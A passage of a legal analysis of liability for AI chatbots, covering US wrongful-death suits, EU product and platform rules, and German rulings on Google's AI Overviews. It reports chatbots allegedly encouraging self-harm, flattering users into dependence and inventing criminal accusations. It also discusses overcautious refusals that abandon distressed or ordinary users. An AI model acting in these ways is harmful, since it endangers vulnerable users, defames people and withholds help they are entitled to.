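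*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also disagrees with the ruling. The critics' argument is strong for the conversations themselves, because a user reads and answers them much as he would a letter, but weaker for an age check or a safety warning, which a company could add without changing what adults can read.

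Garcia, Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the decision or a jury could hear the evidence. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories of this kind might give plaintiffs "false hope", and the settlement leaves open whether that warning was right. It also shows that a plaintiff who survives an early motion can obtain a settlement without a final ruling that the app was defective.

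### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, it is strong evidence of an alternative design, because OpenAI already had the tool. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm but never ended the conversations.

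OpenAI answered in November 2025 that its chatbot had not caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before using it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the service and broken its terms, which required parental consent for minors.

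The hundred referrals help both sides. They are evidence that OpenAI had built a safeguard and that it often worked. They also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger, which makes it harder for OpenAI to call the harm unforeseeable. The jury would have to decide whether repeating the same advice was enough when the user kept returning to the subject.

*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December 1 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal, and the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on that argument, and no jury has heard *Raine*.

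### Whether the design caused the harm

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the defect in fact contributed to the injury and that the connection is close enough for the law to hold the company responsible. In California, a defect can be a cause if it was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it was not the only one, so a user's earlier suicidal thoughts do not automatically defeat a claim. However, courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's fault and the death.

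New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, considered how far that chain can extend in a case about social media. In 2022 Payton Gendron, then 18, killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and victims' relatives sued several platforms, alleging that the companies had designed them to be addictive and had helped to radicalize him. On November 23, 2026, the court dismissed the claims by four votes to three. The judges had been asked whether social media platforms are products (New York Court of Appeals, *Case Issue Statements*, 2026), but the majority did not need to settle that question.

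Goldman (2026) explains in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that the court gave different reasons for different companies. It upheld the dismissal of claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230, because the plaintiffs had not identified which of their features were supposedly addictive. For Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, the majority relied on causation, holding that the actions of the shooter, Gendron, were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain".

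Judge Caitlin Halligan joined the majority but agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged addictive design, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the case. Halligan objected that the alleged addiction had harmed the gunman, who then planned an attack on other people. She also thought the plaintiffs could not separate the design from the racist content, because their case needed that content to link the platforms to the shooting.

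Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the dissenters, would have let juries decide whether the frequency of mass shootings had put the companies on notice (Reuters, *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting*, 2026). She also cited Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict" (Peltz, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, 2026). Her position fits the usual practice of leaving foreseeability to a jury. Halligan replied that liability based on a correlation between social media use and violence would have almost no limit.

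The majority limited its conclusion to cases in which the design harmed someone other than the plaintiff. *Raine* differs because the user himself died. Two suits test this difference. Both concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to the Daily Journal (2026), a state case concerns ChatGPT's alleged role in her death, and a federal case concerns its alleged role in his. In April 2026 Judge Seeborg refused to pause the federal case. The reasoning in the Buffalo ruling would be a greater obstacle to the claim over Adams's death, but California courts do not have to follow it.

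OpenAI made a similar argument about a shooting at Florida State University, telling a federal court that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence depends heavily on what the shooter told ChatGPT. A social network may have a record only of what someone watched, but an assistant's user may describe a plan in detail. If the chat records contain such a plan, the harm was easier to foresee than it was in Buffalo.

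Other courts have more readily separated design from content. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts let the state sue Meta over Instagram features that allegedly addict young people. The court reasoned that the alleged harm came from the platform's design, not from the information published there, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). A Los Angeles jury had already found Meta and Google negligent and awarded one user $6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY TikTok Addiction Case Hinges on State’s Standing to Sue* (2026). Meta asked the judge to overturn that verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

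AI developers can't easily make Meta's argument, because their own models generate the replies. But they can argue that the plaintiff is really complaining about particular sentences, which raises the same problem as the mushroom book. A plaintiff can best avoid this by identifying a design change, such as a time limit or a transfer to a human counsellor, that would have prevented the harm whatever the chatbot said.

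### Suits by state attorneys general

A state can sue without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. The eight states rely on consumer protection laws, according to *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026).

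The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety while selling a harmful product. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists encouragement of delusions, dangerous medical advice, and a failure to discourage suicide and violence among the alleged harms. The states also object to ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion, which they describe as ways of making users dependent. They say OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and rated its app as suitable from age 12 or 13 despite the risks.

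OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. These protections may help OpenAI show that it takes care now, but they do not rebut allegations about what it told parents before it introduced them. A state must still prove that the earlier statements were misleading. Internal test results could matter more here than in a wrongful death suit, because advertising safety after recording serious failures is evidence of deception.

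### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and covers AI systems whether they run on a device or online. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider foreseeable misuse and the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after release. A maker that still controls the product after release can also be liable for a defect caused by an update or by the lack of a necessary security update.

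The directive makes technical cases easier to prove. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, so records of safety tests remain valuable even though careful testing is not a complete defence.

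The directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and loss of data, with exceptions for some professional property and data. Personal injury includes medically recognized psychological harm. The directive does not cover damage to reputation, so someone an assistant falsely accuses of a crime must usually turn to national defamation law. A person who develops a recognized psychiatric illness because of the accusation might try to claim for the illness, but that would stretch a directive meant for unsafe products.

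Information is not a product under the directive, which gives media files and e-books as examples of content outside its scope. This follows *VI v. Krone-Verlag* (2021), a case about an Austrian newspaper that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a painful skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the mistaken advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

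It is unclear how courts will apply this to an assistant that gives the same advice, because the advice is information but the software that composed it is a product. In *Krone* the error had nothing to do with the newspaper as a physical object, whereas an assistant's purpose is to compose answers. That seems a good reason to treat dangerous advice as a possible defect, although a court could hold that the exclusion for information covers the answer. Claims about age checks or a failure to respond to a crisis avoid much of this uncertainty.

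### Three American proposals

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law. People, states and the federal government could sue over defective design, missing warnings or broken promises. The bill would also stop developers from using their terms of service to waive liability. Unlike the European directive, it counts reputational injury as a harm. This could let someone present a false accusation as a product defect, although the constitutional rules on defamation might still apply.

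Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would protect AI developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model's abilities and limits, and the specification for how it should behave. The protection would not cover a developer's reckless or wilful misconduct. The professional would remain responsible for using the tool with care.

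The two bills overlap less than their opposite aims suggest. The RISE Act would not protect a company from a suit over a teenager's private conversations, because the teenager uses the assistant directly rather than through a professional. Where the Act applies, it rewards disclosure more than repair. A developer might keep its protection after publishing a known weakness, even if a cheap change would have removed it. Disclosure would still help a doctor decide when to distrust the tool.

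EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, written with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, would place duties directly on chatbot companies. It would require clear notice that a chatbot is not human, limit the use of personal data for manipulative companion features, and bar chatbots from claiming they can give qualified medical or legal advice. It would apply to chatbots for adults as well as children, and would leave existing product liability and negligence claims in place.

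Neither Senate bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. The People-First Chatbot Bill is model legislation, so it has no force until a legislature enacts it.

### What developers have changed

The lawsuits give developers reasons to detect crises, limit emotional companionship, estimate users' ages and keep records of testing. Character.AI made the most drastic change, announcing on October 29, 2025, that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime. It offered these users other features, such as making stories and videos, and introduced new age checks.

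The company said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content controls worked perfectly. That explanation closely matches the design claims in *Garcia*, but the lawsuit may not have been the only cause of the change. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before, and California had recently passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

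OpenAI published a post about its plans for better safeguards on August 26, 2025, the day Raine's parents sued. Bloomberg Law reports that the plans included easier access to emergency services and changes to how ChatGPT blocked content. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. On September 29 it introduced parental controls, which let parents set quiet hours, turn off memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

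OpenAI followed with an age prediction system in January 2026. The system uses signals such as when an account is active and how the person uses it to estimate whether that person is an adult. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings, which adults can remove by proving their age. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had explained the policy in September 2025, saying the company put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom.

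These changes address several of the defects that plaintiffs allege, but their timing doesn't show how much was due to lawsuits rather than publicity, regulation or the companies' own concern. If a safeguard proves cheap and effective, a later plaintiff can cite it as the alternative design that a competitor should have used. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a company's own later repairs to prove its earlier fault, because that would discourage repairs, although California has long allowed such evidence in strict liability cases.

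### People who need to talk

Critics of these suits worry that developers will respond by making assistants abandon people in distress. The refusal threshold supports this concern, because a conversation may earn a developer a few cents while a wrongful death suit can cost millions of dollars.

A refusal may also be dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in 100,000 dies after a careful and supportive conversation, and two in 100,000 die after an abrupt refusal. If families can sue successfully only after a conversation, companies have a legal incentive to choose the response that causes twice as many deaths. A court could reduce this incentive by treating an abrupt refusal as a possible design defect too. *Nally* shows why that might be difficult, since courts are more willing to hold people liable for causing harm than for failing to help.

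Some users do report benefits. In *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots*, Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty said it stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group and relied on users' own accounts, so the figure does not show how many lives the app saved. Still, these reports are a reason not to count every emotional conversation as a risk.

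Because crisis detection makes mistakes, the choice of response matters more. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would find 1,425 people at risk and flag 9,985 others. If a flag ended the conversation, about seven people would be cut off by mistake for each one correctly identified. If a flag only led to a crisis line and a calmer reply, the mistakes would do much less harm.

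In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND tested how well assistants made such distinctions. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and compared the answers with clinicians' ratings of each question's risk. None of the assistants directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones, but Gemini often declined even those. The assistants did not reliably distinguish the levels of risk in between. Newer models may do better, and tests of single questions can't show how assistants respond over weeks of conversation.

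In October 2025, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems. He promised to relax the restrictions for adults. A developer under legal pressure may therefore refuse only some users if it can tell who is at risk and its other customers object.

The families accuse the companies of encouraging suicide, deepening dependence and failing to involve another person. Companies could address these allegations without making the assistant refuse to talk. A court could require an assistant to stop encouraging self-harm, stay in the conversation and help the user reach someone, without requiring it to discuss methods or continue a romantic role-play. Developers would then have a reason to test whole conversations and keep the results, including how often the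 assistant abandoned someone who only wanted to talk.

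## The EU Digital Services Act: exemptions from liability and duties to manage risk

The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022 to govern online intermediaries, which are services that carry, store or help users find what other people publish. One part of the Act exempts these services from liability for other people's content. The exemptions resemble Section 230, except that a European host loses its protection if it learns of illegal content and leaves it up. Another part requires the largest services to assess and reduce the harm they might cause across the EU. The two parts work independently, so a company can be liable for an AI assistant's answer as the company's own statement and also have a duty to manage the risk of such answers.

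### The exemptions

Article 4 exempts mere conduits, which are companies such as internet access providers that transmit information for their users. To qualify, a company must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information. Article 5 exempts caching, which means keeping temporary copies so that information reaches other users faster. The company must leave the information unchanged and promptly delete its copy when it learns that the original is gone or that a court has ordered its removal.

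Article 6 covers hosting, which means storing information at a user's request, as social networks do. A host is exempt from liability as long as it does not know of the illegal content. To be exempt from claims for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must quickly remove or block the content to stay exempt.

Article 16 sets out how people can give a host that knowledge. The host must offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. The person reporting it should explain why it is illegal and give its exact location, usually a web address. A notice establishes knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination.

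Article 8 bars EU countries from requiring intermediaries to monitor everything they transmit or store. Under Article 7, intermediaries that voluntarily look for illegal content in good faith do not lose an exemption from liability just for doing so. European companies therefore have less reason to fear the result in *Stratton Oakmont*, where moderation exposed Prodigy to liability.

Articles 4 to 6 let courts order even an exempt intermediary to stop or prevent an infringement, so the exemptions matter most when an injured person wants compensation.

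### Why a composed answer may not qualify

All three exemptions concern information that a user of the service provides. According to the Act's preamble, they do not cover information that comes from the company itself. Someone who asks an assistant whether a doctor has a criminal record provides only a question. If the assistant wrongly answers that the doctor was convicted, the developer has not transmitted or stored anyone else's accusation.

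Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is nevertheless a hosting service, because it stores users' prompts and the "custom GPTs" that users configure for particular purposes. They may be right, but the exemption applies to particular information, not to everything a company does. If a user writes a false accusation against a neighbour into the instructions of a custom GPT, OpenAI can plausibly claim to be hosting those instructions. It has a much weaker claim to be hosting a second accusation that ChatGPT invents when someone uses the custom GPT.

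The position of search engines is less clear, because the Act does not assign them to any of the three exemptions. Lorente and Gardhouse recount that the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to give search engines the same protection as caching services, but the final text left this out. They conclude that search engines are hosts too, since they store queries to personalise results. This seems a weak reason to exempt the results, because the user provided only the query, not the pages or summaries that came back.

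The complaint procedure was also designed for stored content, such as a post that stays at one address until somebody removes it. Because a generated answer has no such address, the company has to change future answers instead of deleting a stored one.

### The Munich injunction

A Munich publishing group sells books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. In January 2026, when someone typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam. The AI Overview for that search began by saying that yes, the shop was known for dubious business practices. A second overview six days later was similar. Together, the overviews accused the group of luring customers into subscriptions, billing them after phone calls that never took place, and changing its name to avoid being identified. They also included advice on how readers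 could protect themselves. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about other businesses, did not mention the publishers.

On February 2 the publishers' lawyers demanded by letter and email that Google stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process a complaint sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they used to resubmit it. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

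The publishers asked for an injunction. Google answered that it had only displayed third parties' information automatically. Under German case law, a search engine has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation, and Google argued that this one was not obvious. It could not know whether the publishers had links to the other businesses, and customers had complained online about undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment reminders.

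In its judgment of May 28, 2026, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), rejected most of this defence. German law distinguishes between causing a violation directly and contributing to someone else's. The court held that Google had caused this one directly, because the overview was Google's own content. The overview reworded and reordered the search results, with an opening "yes", headings and advice. Above all, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, including the supposed connection between the publishers and the other businesses. The court held Google responsible for the results because it had introduced the system and only it could influence the algorithms.

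The invented claims are the strongest basis for the ruling, since nobody else could have been their source. The argument from control is weaker, because Google also controls the algorithms that rank ordinary links, and German courts do not treat those links as Google's statements. The argument from wording has the widest consequences, because it could apply to any paraphrase, even an accurate one. The court applied it to some claims that might have come from customer reviews, reasoning that Google had adopted them by rewording them and so could not argue that it had only displayed other people's statements. Because the claims were seriously damaging to the publishers' reputation, Google also had to show that they were true, and anonymous reviews were not enough. A developer might therefore face the same difficulty if its assistant accurately summarised angry reviews without making clear that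 it was only reporting what customers had written.

### Links, caution and the gap in protection

Google argued that users could follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this does not relieve a speaker of liability. German press law already protects people against a misleading front page that makes sense on its own, since many people read no further. The overview likewise looked like a finished answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. It gave less weight to user caution than the Georgia court did in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

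The court also explained why it did not follow two rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In 2013 the Federal Court held Google responsible for its search suggestions, but normally only after notice. In 2018 it limited search engines' duties to obvious violations that someone had reported, partly because the internet would be unusable without search and partly because a search engine cannot investigate strangers' web pages. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because people can find their way around the web with links alone and Google can compare a summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone.

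The court reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, people harmed by invented claims would often have no remedy. They could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims, and Google could ignore any false claim that took some investigation to disprove. The same objection applies to giving developers Section 230 immunity for invented accusations. It shows that someone other than the victim should be responsible, but not whether that responsibility should begin before a complaint.

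The judges said one might consider requiring Google to check a statement only after someone had reported it, but they left the point open because the publishers had reported theirs twice. They did hold, however, that such a duty could not be limited to obvious violations. A developer in Google's position must therefore at least compare an answer with its sources when someone complains about it. A host's position is easier. Article 16 requires it to consider every notice and tell the sender what it decided, but a notice does not by itself end the host's exemption if assessing it would take a detailed legal examination.

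### What the injunction costs Google

The order prohibits Google from repeating the listed claims, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google must also pay 80% of the court costs. The court did not prohibit a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection company, because it was not damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google and the publishers had not shown it was false.

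For a developer deciding when its assistant should refuse, a first false answer costs little, but repeating it after an order to stop could cost a great deal. German law does not require fault for such an order, but it does require intent or negligence for damages of this kind. The developer therefore risks mainly legal fees until an order is made, after which it has a strong reason to prevent those particular statements from recurring.

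It may do so by switching off summaries for that company's name, which would also withhold accurate information. The later overview was a better solution because it corrected the confusion and still answered the question. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning, so it is unclear how much the complaint contributed. Changing the text did not end the case, because the court saw a risk that the algorithms would produce the old claims again, and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did.

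The court held that Google could not rely on the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act because it was doing more than hosting. But it also observed that the exemption still allows orders to stop an infringement, and the publishers wanted only an order. The finding therefore mattered less here than it would in a suit for damages, where the exemption could protect a host that had received no notice from liability.

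The judgment is an interim injunction, which a court can grant quickly on evidence such as sworn statements, without a full trial. Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it would appeal, according to The Star's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). No appeal ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### A different view in Berlin

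Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, described the same kind of summary very differently. A perfume distributor lost a suit for trademark infringement and unfair competition over how Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode (Google's conversational version of search) answered requests for "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate famous ones. The answers named the distributor's brands and linked to sellers of the imitations.

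A company infringes a trademark in this way only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and the court held that Google had not. It reasoned that a reasonably attentive user sees the AI summary as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. The summary's content depended on what third parties had published, and there was no sign that Google favoured its advertisers. The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume distributor do not compete, and Google was not promoting the imitators' business.

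SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, suggests the two rulings may be compatible. The summaries in Berlin largely stayed within their sources, while those in Munich added claims and advice. This explains the different outcomes but not all of the reasoning. The Berlin judges wrote that users would understand the text as a summary of other people's content even if it did not expressly refer to its sources. The Munich judges thought users would take it as a self-contained answer.

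The courts also meant different things by control. The Munich court considered who could change the system, which is always the developer, while the Berlin court considered who determined what a particular answer contained, which is almost never anybody at the company. The Munich approach seems better suited to false accusations, because only the developer can make the next answer more accurate. The Berlin approach makes more sense in trademark law, where the question is whose advertising a text is. The Berlin ruling is of little help on complaints, because the perfume distributor expressly declined to argue that Google had failed to act after notice.

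*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Grünecker, defends the Berlin approach as closer to how AI search works. It warns that companies would restrict answers too much if every generated answer counted as their own statement. It also cites an EU code of practice on AI-generated content, which relies on transparency and risk management and does not treat every output as the developer's own statement. The warning is reasonable, especially for summaries of critical reviews. The argument from the code is weak, because rules about labelling and documentation do not determine who is liable when an output defames someone.

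### Other German rulings

Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability, but he does not discuss the Berlin ruling, and the cases he lists rest on different laws. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could be unlawful under competition law. According to PPC Land, it dismissed the case, brought by a surgeon, because the overview was not false. Later that month a Hamburg court applied the law of personality rights, which protects reputation among other things, to a chatbot's fabrication. In May 2026 an appeal court in Hamm found similar responsibility under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That appeal could produce the first guidance from Germany's highest civil court, though not necessarily on defamation.

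A more recent case closely resembles the Munich one. In August 2026 a doctor learned that Google's AI Mode attributed a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits to him when someone searched for his name with the German word for being released from one's duties. The conviction and lawsuits all concerned another former professor. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the doctor wrote to Google the same day and that Google replied it would take no action. A lawyer's warning in September also failed. In interim proceedings, a regional court in Aachen then prohibited the false statements. Comparing the answer with its sources would have easily revealed the error, so the case supports the Munich judges' view that it is reasonable to require such a check.

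A Munich court also considered the user's part in an output in a copyright case published by Gesetze Bayern (2025). It held the operators of a language model liable for infringing outputs because they controlled what the model produced. It accepted that this control could pass to a user who provoked the output, but not when the prompt was simple. The operators have appealed. If courts applied the same reasoning to harm to reputation, a developer would be liable for a false reply to a neutral question, but perhaps not for a defamatory one that a user had used elaborate prompts to obtain.

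### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

The Act's duties to manage risk apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, once the European Commission designates them. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users, more than three times the threshold. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that companies supply these figures themselves. Only Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, were already in the category.

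Lawyers had argued for some time about whether an assistant could be a search engine. The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format", in wording quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Lorente and Gardhouse think ChatGPT clearly qualifies when it searches the web. They cite a 2025 figure that it did so for 46% of queries. They argue that a written summary counts as a format, and that a search engine need not cover every website, since Google also leaves out many pages. They also rely on the preamble of the EU's AI Act, which describes a chatbot that searches websites and combines the results into one answer as a possible search engine.

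They go further and argue that ChatGPT performs the same function when it answers from training alone, because the model stores knowledge from the web and retrieves it on request. This is much less convincing. A model answering this way does not search any website, cannot find a page published yesterday, and often cannot identify where a claim came from. People use it for a similar purpose, but the definition also describes what the service does.

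Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) makes a broader case for designation, based on the Act's purpose. If people get their information from assistants instead of lists of links, exempting assistants would leave some of the largest risks unsupervised. That is a good policy argument, but a court would still have to reconcile it with the definition.

The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and did not separate its functions. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the figure of 159.1 million covers only users of the search function, not ChatGPT's whole European audience. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging. However, a designated company must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that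 ordinary chat could be one.

A teenager may confide in ChatGPT for months without triggering a web search. If chat is a related system, OpenAI must assess how such conversations affect teenagers' mental health. If it is not, the Act's strictest duties may cover a question about train times but not the conversations behind some of the most serious American lawsuits.

OpenAI has four months from its designation to comply, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, while Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the duties apply from January 2027. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, which does not fit a four-month period beginning on August 31. As of early December, the deadline therefore appears to be a few weeks away.

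### One risk, from assessment to fine

Suppose OpenAI examines the risk that ChatGPT falsely accuses real people of crimes. Article 34 requires it to consider several kinds of systemic risk, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. A false accusation can be illegal under national law and violate a person's right to private life, so it belongs in both categories. OpenAI would have to estimate how likely and how serious such accusations are, and how the design of the service contributes to them. It could ask ChatGPT in many languages about a sample of people, including people with common names and people about whom little is written, and compare answers with and without retrieval.

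The company has to repeat the assessment every year, and before it introduces a function likely to have a critical effect on the risks. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be harder for AI companies than for older online services, because their models and features change quickly and there is little guidance. A developer in a hurry to release a model update has a reason to decide that the update isn't important enough to need a new assessment.

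Under Article 35, OpenAI must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, paying particular attention to how those measures affect fundamental rights. Suppose, with invented figures, that Europeans ask the assistant a million questions a month about possible wrongdoing by named people, and that 2,000 of the answers contain a false accusation. One in 100 of these false accusations leads to a complaint, and the company resolves every complaint correctly. Automatically checking answers against sources would remove 80% of the false accusations but also 1% of the accurate answers.

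| Measure | False accusations remaining | Accurate answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 0 |
| Correction after complaints | 1,980 | 0 |
| Comparison with sources | 400 | 9,980 |
| Refusing all such questions | 0 | 998,000 |

Handling complaints well barely reduces the total number of false accusations, because so few of the people affected ever learn what the assistant said about them. Refusal leaves the fewest false accusations. But the fundamental rights OpenAI has to consider include freedom of expression and information, so it should also count the 998,000 accurate answers that users would lose. Comparing answers with sources seems easiest to defend as proportionate here, since it removes most of the false accusations and loses only one accurate answer in 100. If the check blocked half of the accurate answers, the choice would be much harder.

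Every year an independent auditor, paid by the company, checks whether the company has met its duties. If the auditor finds failings, the company has a month to report how it will fix them or explain why it will not. The auditor would need to look closely at how OpenAI chose its sample, because a test using only politicians and film stars might show few errors and miss the lesser-known people who are most exposed to them.

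The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover for breaking the Act intentionally or negligently. But a false accusation by an AI assistant does not in itself prove a breach. The Commission would have to show, for example, that OpenAI had ignored the risk or had chosen plainly inadequate measures.

In May 2026 the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risks from illegal products. PPC Land points out that the fine came about two years after Temu's designation as a very large online platform, so a developer could release several generations of models before a similar case against it ended. This delay weakens the threat of a fine, and politics may weaken it further. Verfassungsblog notes that the Commission, a political body, is the sole enforcer of these duties for the largest services, and that the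 US government has been pressing the EU over its digital rules.

### Both parts at once

ChatGPT can be a search engine, which the Act defines as an intermediary service, even if its answers are treated as OpenAI's own statements. Google Search is an example of this overlap: the Commission designated it in 2023, and three years later the Munich court held Google liable for a summary that Google Search displayed. Google acts as an intermediary when it links to a publisher's page, but as a speaker when it displays a summary containing an invented claim about a scam. Designation requires the company to manage the risks of the whole service, but does not exempt it from liability for its own statements.

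The Commission can investigate an assistant under the Act without designating it separately. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok, which operates within X, a service the Commission had already designated as a very large platform.

Because the two parts are separate, a company can comply with one and still violate the other. In the example, a developer that compares answers with sources might pass its audit, but any of the 400 people it still falsely accuses could ask a German court for an order. If the developer instead corrected every reported error within an hour, it might avoid lawsuits for years and still fail to manage the risk to people who never complain.

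Article 54 connects the two parts to some extent by allowing people who use a service to claim compensation for harm they suffer from a breach of the Act. A user who followed dangerous advice might therefore argue that OpenAI had failed to assess a known risk. Someone who has never used ChatGPT but is defamed by it may not qualify, and the EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover damage to reputation.

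### What developers have reason to do

Under the Munich ruling, a developer benefits from being able to trace each claim in an answer to a source. It can then check a disputed answer in minutes, correct it, and show a court what it did. Grünecker's lawyers similarly recommend that companies trace outputs to their sources, investigate complaints and correct inaccurate answers. This favours assistants that retrieve documents over those that answer from training, which may have no source to check an answer against. On questions about people, the easiest way to comply would be for an assistant to state only what the retrieved pages support.

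Checking an answer against its sources prevents invented claims, but the sources themselves may be wrong. If a newspaper falsely reports that a doctor lost her licence, an accurate summary passes the check. The Munich reasoning about customer reviews suggests that the developer might still be liable for repeating the story in its own words. That would give the developer a reason to have its assistant quote the newspaper or write "the newspaper reports that" instead of stating the claim as fact. Attribution helps readers, but under German law it does not automatically excuse repeating someone else's false accusation.

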